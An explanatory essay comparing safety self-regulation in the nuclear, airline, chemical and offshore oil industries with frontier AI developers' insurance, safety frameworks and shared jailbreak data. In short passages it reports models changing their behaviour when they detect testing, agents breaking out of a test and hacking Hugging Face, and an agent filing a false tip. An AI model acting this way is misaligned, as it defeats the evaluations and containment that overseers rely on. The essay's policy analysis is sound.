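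The founder's family was in danger. One of his sons, Alexis, died after an explosion at the works in 1857, and a grandson, Lammot, died in another at a dynamite plant in New Jersey in 1884. Workers ran a much greater risk. An explosion in 1818 killed more than 30 people, and by the time the Brandywine mills closed in 1921, explosions there had killed more than 200.

Personal danger probably did make the du Ponts more careful, though any owner would have had reason to design the mills as they did, to protect the buildings and trained workers. The danger did not persuade them to leave a profitable business, even after members of the family were killed. Nor did it give them much reason to care about safety at other companies, because an explosion at a rival's mill could leave their own mills on the Brandywine undamaged. DuPont and its main competitors formed the Gunpowder Trade Association in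 1872 to control prices.

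## What made fear produce cooperation, and do AI developers have it?

The du Ponts' own lives were in danger, but this did not lead them to cooperate with rivals on safety. The utility executives who founded INPO in 1979 were in no physical danger. A worse disaster doesn't guarantee better cooperation either. Bhopal killed thousands of people and Three Mile Island killed nobody, but the scheme the chemical companies created was weaker than INPO.

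The table compares the three industries on seven conditions that might explain why fear achieved more in some than in others.

| Condition | Nuclear power (INPO) | Airlines (joint safety team and pooled data) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that outsiders blamed on the whole industry | Three Mile Island | Only the worst crashes, and briefly | Bhopal |
| A financial link between firms | A mutual insurer and a shared fund for accidents | Weak | Share prices fell together until about 1990, but nobody shared a bill |
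| Gain from a rival's slowness | Little, because utilities served different regions | Passengers, but safety data seldom decides who gets them | Sales |
| Safety that firms can measure | Shutdowns, radiation doses, grades | Near misses, flight records, accidents | Emissions, accidents |
| A penalty for leaving or cheating | Dearer insurance, or none | Closer attention from the FAA | Expulsion, which the association never used in the 1990s |
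| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC, which can close a plant | The FAA, which takes part | None that relied on it |
| Few and stable members | 26 utilities in 2010 | 46 airlines, with nearly all flights | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies |
| Result | Firms inspect and press one another | Firms share warnings and data | No faster fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |

The chemical programme differs most from the other two in the last three conditions. A company could ignore its promises at little risk, no regulator backed them, and most companies never made them. Better measurement did not make up for these weaknesses. Chemical plants reported their emissions in a public register, while INPO keeps its grades secret, but outsiders could only use the register to see that members were not improving any faster than other companies.

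A financial link seems less essential, since airlines lose little from one another's crashes and share information anyway. But this sharing is a small burden for them. INPO's members accept inspection by their peers and criticism of their chief executives, and they have much stronger reasons to do so than airlines would. Three industries are too few to show how much each of the seven conditions mattered. Offshore oil is a useful fourth case because people there tried to copy INPO.

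### An INPO for oil

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and the well spilled more than 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that investigated proposed a safety institute modelled on INPO. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, argued that oil companies had the same motive as the utilities, because the whole industry's future depended on its worst performers. The oil companies also had plenty of money, and because the seabed belongs to the public, the government could refuse drilling rights to any company that would not join.

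The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on the industry's behalf. People from the industry had told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every offshore company to run a safety management programme.

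In March 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. API approves the Center's board members and annual plans, according to Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*. Membership is compulsory only for API members that operate offshore. In May 2016 the Center's members were 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 service companies, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. By March 2021 it had 11 operators, 3 drilling contractors and 4 service companies, in an industry with about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors.

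The National Academies suggested that the fees, and the duty to undergo audits and hand over the results, put companies off joining. The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied that its members already accounted for much of the money and labour spent offshore, and that everyone could use its methods, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). But this also means that a company can use the methods without paying the fees or undergoing the audits.

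The Center has done some good. After the spill, the federal regulator finally made safety management programmes compulsory, and since 2015 only auditors accredited by the Center have been allowed to check them. The audits became more consistent, but the third round, which covered 52 programmes, still relied on a checklist, and most of the faults it found were in the same five areas as in the second round. Half the faults concerned policies that companies had written down but not properly put into practice. Delimatsis and colleagues found that the regulator mainly penalised missed deadlines and had yet to compare the audits with accident records. It is therefore hard to tell whether the scheme made drilling safer.

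Ellis, INPO's former head, argued in a 2015 talk that other industries cannot replicate INPO. He said a single event, the Three Mile Island accident, had transformed the nuclear industry. Utilities were also regional and competed less, used almost identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. Oil companies had a transforming event in the Deepwater Horizon spill but lacked the other conditions. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal agency that took over offshore regulation after the spill, warned that oil companies might resist inspections that could reveal confidential techniques to competitors.

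Ellis's list explains a lot, but airlines compete directly and still cooperate, so competition alone can't rule out cooperation. Two of the Center's main weaknesses also came from choices, API's to keep control of it and the government's not to make membership a condition of drilling.

AI developers look worse on Ellis's list than the oil companies did. They have had no accident like Three Mile Island, they compete for the same customers across much of the world, and they guard their methods closely. But they build their models in broadly similar ways, so an inspector from one company would understand another's work. That would make the inspections useful, but it would also make companies hesitate to allow them.

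### Who would pay for an AI disaster?

At least one AI developer believes that an accident at a rival could hurt it too. In its prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nuclear utilities believed much the same in 1979. But unlike AI developers, the utilities also have an insurer that charges badly run plants more and a legal duty to help pay for one another's accidents.

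AI developers can't even buy much ordinary insurance. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion liability. The head of one AI insurer said that nobody sells the billions of dollars of cover that the largest developers would gladly buy.

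Insurers are wary partly because AI losses could all occur together. A fault in a popular model affects all its users at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not the thousands of claims that might follow one AI provider's mistake (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

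Many insurers are therefore excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has produced clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI, and National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar clauses will spread to policies that protect executives. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. These mostly concern businesses that use AI, but they may put some indirect pressure on developers, because a business that can't insure itself against a model's mistakes has a reason to choose a safer model.

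Insurers could still become enforcers, as they did for INPO. Before they cover a model, they often run simulations to see how frequently it goes wrong, which amounts to an audit. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested using insurance to strengthen the voluntary safety accord of September 2026. If someone reported a safety problem inside a company under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover its executives' personal liability.

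Sacks's proposal would get executives' attention, but it would attach a penalty to the report itself, which might lead them to prefer that nobody reported anything. American pilots began to report their mistakes in large numbers under a system that protected them from punishment for doing so. INPO's insurer avoids much of this problem because it relies on inspectors' grades rather than on companies reporting their own mistakes.

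Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. On its own, this would give developers less reason to watch one another, because taxpayers would pay for the accident. A shared fund like the nuclear one would give them more reason. If the eleven companies near the front of AI development split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe about $9 billion, more than half of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). A company facing such a bill would want to know how carefully its rivals were testing.

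Some AI developers already make large payments to rivals, but these have a different effect. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029. SpaceXAI would lose a great deal if Anthropic collapsed, so it has some interest in Anthropic avoiding a ruinous accident. But Anthropic pays for the computing power whether or not it uses it safely.

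No fund or insurance policy could cover the harm that developers say they fear most. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Bloomberg Law adds that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes civilisation-scale harm. A financial link could still make developers more careful about accidents that cost billions, and some of that care might also prevent worse ones.

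### The prize for staying ahead

An AI developer can gain customers quickly when a rival falls behind, whereas a utility in 1979 gained almost nothing when a reactor three states away stood idle. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of several of its recent models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

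Investors have also priced in a great deal of future success. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in the previous funding round (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). Thezvi estimates that it had by then committed roughly $800 billion to computing. The company will owe that money whether or not it slows down, and it needs fast growth to pay.

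thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company that thinks this way could still share safety findings when doing so does it little harm, as airlines do. Its hope of winning through self-improving AI would be a much bigger obstacle if the companies tried to agree on how fast to develop AI.

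### Can anyone measure how safe a model is?

A reactor runs the same way whether or not inspectors are watching, even if its operators behave differently, but AI models can recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls this a significant limitation on the company's ability to assess safety, and adds that models sometimes develop abilities that may go unnoticed until after release.

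Existing tests are still good enough to influence some decisions. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI held back a new model in late September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations. A bad result shows that a model can misbehave. Good results are harder to trust, because the model may have behaved well because it noticed it was being tested.

This makes peer pressure difficult. Utility executives have to answer for a bad grade from INPO, but an AI company could dispute the test that gave it a bad grade, and a good grade might be undeserved. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says that developers must keep investing in scientifically valid ways to test models, because regulation will otherwise be weaker. Self-regulation will also be weaker without valid tests.

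The nuclear industry's numbers are imperfect too, but its engineers have a fairly good idea of how an emergency shutdown could lead to a meltdown. Researchers know much less about which small failures of an AI model would precede a catastrophe.

### Eleven companies and everybody else

Eleven leading companies would be a manageable number, fewer than half as many companies as INPO had in 2010. But others can compete without joining the agreement. Nobody can run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, and the agency that grants it talks to INPO. A new AI company needs money, chips and talented people, but it doesn't need a licence from any American agency for its models.

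Several developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and no industry body can expel someone who has downloaded a model. In early December 2026 the best of these models was about three months behind the leading public ones. If the leading developers paused for much longer than that, a model nobody controls could catch up. Its makers might also slow down, though, if they had been learning from the leaders' products.

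A small club also has opponents outside it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September 2026 that a handful of powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone's technology should advance. He also opposed exempting them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. His company has a commercial interest in this, but the objection is reasonable, because firms that limit their own competition may be protecting the public or their profits. The du Ponts' association was protecting profits, since it existed to control prices.

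A regulator could help with both problems by including newcomers and checking whether the agreement achieves its purpose. The European Union has an AI law, but the American government has favoured light regulation, and its accord with the leading companies is voluntary. A voluntary arrangement worked badly in finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms including Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of falling house prices.

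### How useful are the comparisons?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about self-regulation. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they use lessons from aviation and nuclear power to make recommendations for industry groups and national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in making frontier AI safer because they use the companies' own expertise and resources, and need not burden them excessively.

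But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which such groups had been key to improving safety, so their study can show how self-regulation works but not how often it fails. The chemical and offshore oil industries suggest that an industry can suffer a terrible accident, sincerely want to avoid another and run a well-organised programme, yet still achieve rather little.

Comparisons with nuclear technology have limits too. Hatz notes that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that outsiders find it hard to check what developers do. People also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do. But Hatz thinks it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. By that reasoning, INPO is useful to AI developers partly because it shows what they would have to build. Developers could create a mutual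 insurer, and governments could require membership, but neither can give AI companies the separate local markets that made it easy for utilities to help one another.

### Learning from accidents that somebody survives

All of these industries learned from disasters they survived. In 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The US Navy set up a new safety system within 54 days, and by early 2011 it had not lost any submarine certified under that system. An AI catastrophe on the scale that developers describe might leave no one to learn from it. If so, the industries' histories could be misleading, because AI developers would need to build institutions before a disaster that these industries built only after one.

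One answer is that people can learn the same lessons from smaller accidents as from a catastrophe. The nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, and airlines learn from flights that land safely. AI developers have had plenty of incidents to learn from since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other cases followed, including one in which an agent submitted a false tip about unsolved murders. These incidents resemble the larger danger in at least one respect, because the systems went beyond limits people had set.

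The oil industry had warnings too. BP, which ran the Deepwater Horizon well, had three dangerous accidents at a Scottish refinery in 2000. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and its pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in 2006. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf of Mexico reported losing control of wells 79 times. In August 2009, eight months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a well off Australia blew out after its cement seal failed. Halliburton had cemented that well, and it also cemented BP's well in the Gulf.

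By BP's own figures, injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But investigators found that the company paid attention to accidents that hurt individual workers, such as falls, and neglected the failures that could blow up a plant. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took a steady fall in its chatbot's harmful answers as evidence that it could control its most powerful agents.

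Companies can also prepare for the wrong disaster. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon thoroughly reformed its safety management, and the industry and government improved their defences against tanker spills. *Changing Business as Usual* says too little of this effort addressed the dangers of deepwater drilling. An industry seems to learn most from small accidents when somebody outside the company investigates them and makes the other companies act on the findings, as happens in aviation.

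Tan doubts that even a frightening incident would slow developers who are already racing to deploy AI. If each developer expects to suffer a catastrophe whether or not it waits, becoming more afraid gives it no reason to wait.

Three Mile Island, by contrast, made the utilities afraid of losing their business, and each could reduce that danger by running its own plant better and pressing the others to do the same. An AI incident could have a similar effect if customers left or a government threatened to close laboratories. The incidents of 2026 frightened many people, including some chief executives, but they had not yet damaged the developers' business in this way. The American nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than thirty years after Three Mile Island, whereas Anthropic was seeking investment at twice its previous valuation two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

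## Has fear of catastrophe started new AI companies and loosened safety promises?

Fear of an AI disaster helped to create some of the leading AI developers, and by late 2026 it had not stopped them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which came out in litigation. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

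Altman presumably thought the technology dangerous, since he asked whether it could be stopped, but he didn't explain what Google would do wrong with it. The writer of another email from the court case was more specific, sharing the recipient's concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to The Tech Emails Files. A person with this fear would dread Hassabis's success even if his AI worked perfectly. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which teams take the fewest precautions.

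The founders had other motives too. In the May email, Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit, but he also wanted the people building it to earn what they might at a startup. He later described the mission as creating "the first general AI", an aim that ambition could explain as well as fear. According to The Decoder, he proposed in the summer of 2015 a five-person leadership that included himself and Musk, with a pay scheme meant to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Metz and Ghaffary (2024), Musk later insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" of dollars to be relevant beside Google, and backed plans to make it a for-profit business.

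These emails are better evidence than public statements, because the writers were not addressing the public. But both sides in the lawsuit chose messages that helped their case. Altman was also trying to win Musk's financial backing, and in February 2016 he asked him for $20 million a year for three years. He may have stressed Google because he knew Musk feared it.

### The promise to stop competing

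In 2018 OpenAI adopted a charter that could have ended such a race. OpenAI said it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

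If every leading company had made this promise and trusted the others to keep it, a company falling behind would have had no reason to deploy an unsafe system in desperation, which is what Tan fears. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The promise also applied only if the rival was ahead, and keeping it would have meant that OpenAI stopped competing when winning was worth the most.

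OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that don't include this promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He sets no trigger for this and doesn't offer to stop competing. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman doesn't mention the charter in the new document, so it is unclear whether the old promise still stands. He does promise to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change.

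Altman had also come to emphasise a different danger, that one group would control AI. That month he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that nobody should have the ring. If that is the main danger, helping the leading developer to finish could make it worse. This argument also allows OpenAI to compete to the end. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had meanwhile restructured as a for-profit and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Its investors could lose a great deal if it ever stepped aside.

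By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly discussing the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A careful rival as advanced as OpenAI would probably have met the charter's two-year condition, but OpenAI could have argued that the rival was not ahead.

### Why found Anthropic and xAI?

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a fear mainly of the technology. He entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, but soon saw serious risks and wondered whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so a careful company could reduce it for the whole industry. He names no company whose success he feared, but he adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

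Amodei wrote this account years later, as the head of the company, so it is weaker evidence than a private email from the time. The founders may also have wanted money, control of their own laboratory or distance from OpenAI's leaders. Fear of the technology alone cannot explain why they built frontier models, because they could have studied safety without competing. They also had to believe that others would build such models anyway and that the world would be safer if Anthropic built them too.

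Musk's reasons for founding xAI are even harder to separate. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. Tan notes that he presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy rivals. But Musk had fallen out with the leaders of one of those rivals, OpenAI. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Musk's lawsuit for more than $130 billion, in which he accuses Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of swindling him. A grudge, a commercial opportunity and a sincere fear of OpenAI could all have led him to found xAI.

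Each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors makes a disaster more likely if the newcomers behave like everyone else. Anthropic's case for existing depends on it being more careful than the other companies and on those companies learning from it.

### Can a careful company improve its rivals?

Amodei calls his answer the "Race to the Top", by which he means giving other companies reasons to adopt better practices. He distinguishes this from the "safer in our hands" argument for hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff and customers. Publishing detailed analyses of risk also helps the public oversee the industry.

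Amodei says, for example, that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. But recruits can read a company's published policy much more easily than they can find out, before joining, how well the company follows it, so this pressure could improve written policies more than behaviour.

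Anthropic also has more influence if it leads, and Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the field. He believes the company's record justifies the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, disagreed and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence.

### Who copied the safety frameworks?

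The best test of Amodei's argument is safety frameworks, in which developers describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic's policy with prompting both, while criticising the company for abandoning its commitments.

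The clearest evidence of copying is in the footnotes of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In October 2024, Anthropic introduced two kinds of report, one on what a model can do and another on whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI adopted both six months later and noted the parallel with Anthropic. It also acknowledged that Meta's framework had influenced how it chose which dangers to track.

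Government pressure, as well as imitation, led companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them, and about twelve companies had done so by December 2025. Since January 2026 California has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, so a rising count no longer shows that companies are choosing to copy one another. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes similar requirements in a New York law and in the European Union's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding rules. GovAI says company frameworks fed into such laws. If so, Anthropic's example may have influenced competitors more through legislation than by persuading them to follow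 it voluntarily.

Chinese developers also adopted the idea, in a weaker form. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a fuller framework for others to adopt, with "red lines" that could restrict a model's development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication, but it has not published the results.

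#### Did companies do what they had written?

Frameworks have led to some real precautions. Anthropic's includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security controls to prevent theft of its models. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website some small lapses it found when it reviewed its first year under the framework. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

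Other precautions followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described a system that cuts its models off from the internet during training and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI might have built parts of it anyway, but a public failure gave it a stronger reason to act than a rival's policy document did.

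Like the members of Responsible Care, AI developers largely set their own goals. California can hold a company to its published framework, but the company decides most of what goes in it. The leading developers also keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* meets the California and European requirements, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework is a separate document. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies can therefore revise their more ambitious promises without asking a regulator.

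### What each company will do alone

The leading companies' safety frameworks are similar in form but differ in how much they depend on what rivals do. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Company | What it plans to do whatever its rivals do | What depends on its rivals |
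|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep or improve its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and publish a risk report every three to six months | Whether it must delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| OpenAI | Put safeguards in place before releasing a model with "High" capabilities, and halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate ones | How strong the safeguards must be, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection |
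| Google DeepMind | Test its models for dangerous capabilities and plan a response | Whether it adopts some of the protections it recommends to the industry |

OpenAI's clause is the most direct. When it announced the framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may weaken its own safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it.

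Under these conditions, companies can't weaken their safeguards secretly, but they can still do so gradually. If every company kept its safeguards slightly stronger than those of its least careful rival, that rival would determine roughly how safe all the others were. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but once a dangerous model is available, a company can nearly always argue that its own contribution is small. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as OpenAI published it.

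Anthropic's policy has more complicated rules for the most capable models, which it defines roughly as those that could replace its researchers or double the speed of AI progress. It promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then use its lead to make the model safe, but only while it believes the lead is significant.
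- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If Anthropic has no clear lead and one competitor is careless, neither promise applies, however careful the other companies are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to. This is how a cautious player behaves in a stag hunt. Such a promise gives rivals a reason to be careful only if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

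### How the promises became conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a list of things it would do alone and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

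Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

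This was less of a reversal than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also put conditions about rivals in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's main change was to build the policy around what had been an exception. The essay acknowledges that outsiders could easily have thought the old promise was binding, and Anthropic had gained goodwill from those who did.

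Fear of catastrophe and commercial pressure would both favour this change, so its wording doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic had hoped its first policy would lead to similar ones elsewhere and eventually to laws, but it admitted in February that only part of this had worked, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Without strong national rules, a company that feared careless rivals would want permission to keep up with them, and so would one that feared losing customers.

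Anthropic made it harder to abuse the new argument that it can go ahead because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If a risk report relies largely on that argument, it must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic must also discuss how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Developers copied earlier safety frameworks, and they could copy the exceptions too.

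#### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI's promise to halt development was soon tested. In August 2026 the company thought its new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and set out stronger safeguards. The company released Astra that month.

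OpenAI had promised to stop only until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the release did not necessarily break that promise. But it had expected to update the framework before any model became this dangerous, and it was still rewriting it in August. OpenAI was therefore deciding which safeguards were adequate while it had a valuable product to release, whereas a nuclear operator in that position would need the NRC's agreement.

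OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and did not know whether they applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It now wants common standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Anthropic had given up its promise to hold back alone, but nine months later, on 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

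## What safety work do rival AI developers share?

A company gives up much less by telling rivals how someone got past its safeguards than by holding back a model. Six companies have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Forum said its members wanted to get safety right because it was the right thing to do and because safer AI would be more useful. Its members include five of the eleven companies near the front of AI development, but not SpaceXAI, Mistral or the Chinese companies.

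The Frontier Model Forum has a very small budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. By comparison, INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010, and Anthropic alone took in more than $3 million an hour in the first half of 2026. In 2024 the Forum spent only about half of its income, according to the tax filing that Siviq reproduces. These figures exclude the time of the members' own experts, who do much of the work. But the Forum's board consists largely of heads of policy and public affairs, whereas INPO's president reports bad grades directly to chief executives.

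### What the Forum has produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. Many explain how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or hack a computer network, and how to stop it from doing so. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on how much a model must know about biology before it may need further tests or stronger safeguards. This comes closest to a common limit, but it is only guidance that companies can ignore without penalty.

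The founding members and several philanthropic donors also set up a $12 million fund for outside research. By November 2025 it had awarded about $9.2 million in 23 grants. One grant paid for a test that measures how well a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. Many of its 322 questions include photographs from real laboratories. Any developer can use the test, so competitors have a common measure and don't each need to build their own.

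In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in their models, such as new jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent),
- attempts by outsiders to break into models or manipulate them, and
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, including the ability to help with weapons or to act without human control.

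All six members have signed it, the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it. The update gives no numbers and no example of a danger that one company spotted and another then fixed, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies exchange useful warnings. Airlines also keep their pooled data confidential, but they have published cases such as the false ground-proximity alarms.

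#### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, which security teams use to score flaws in software. An assessor scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could discover it. Without a common scale, two companies might rate the same jailbreak very differently, and either might spend weeks fixing a harmless one. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says that the Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and invites comments until 21 December. The document includes statements of support from every member except Meta.

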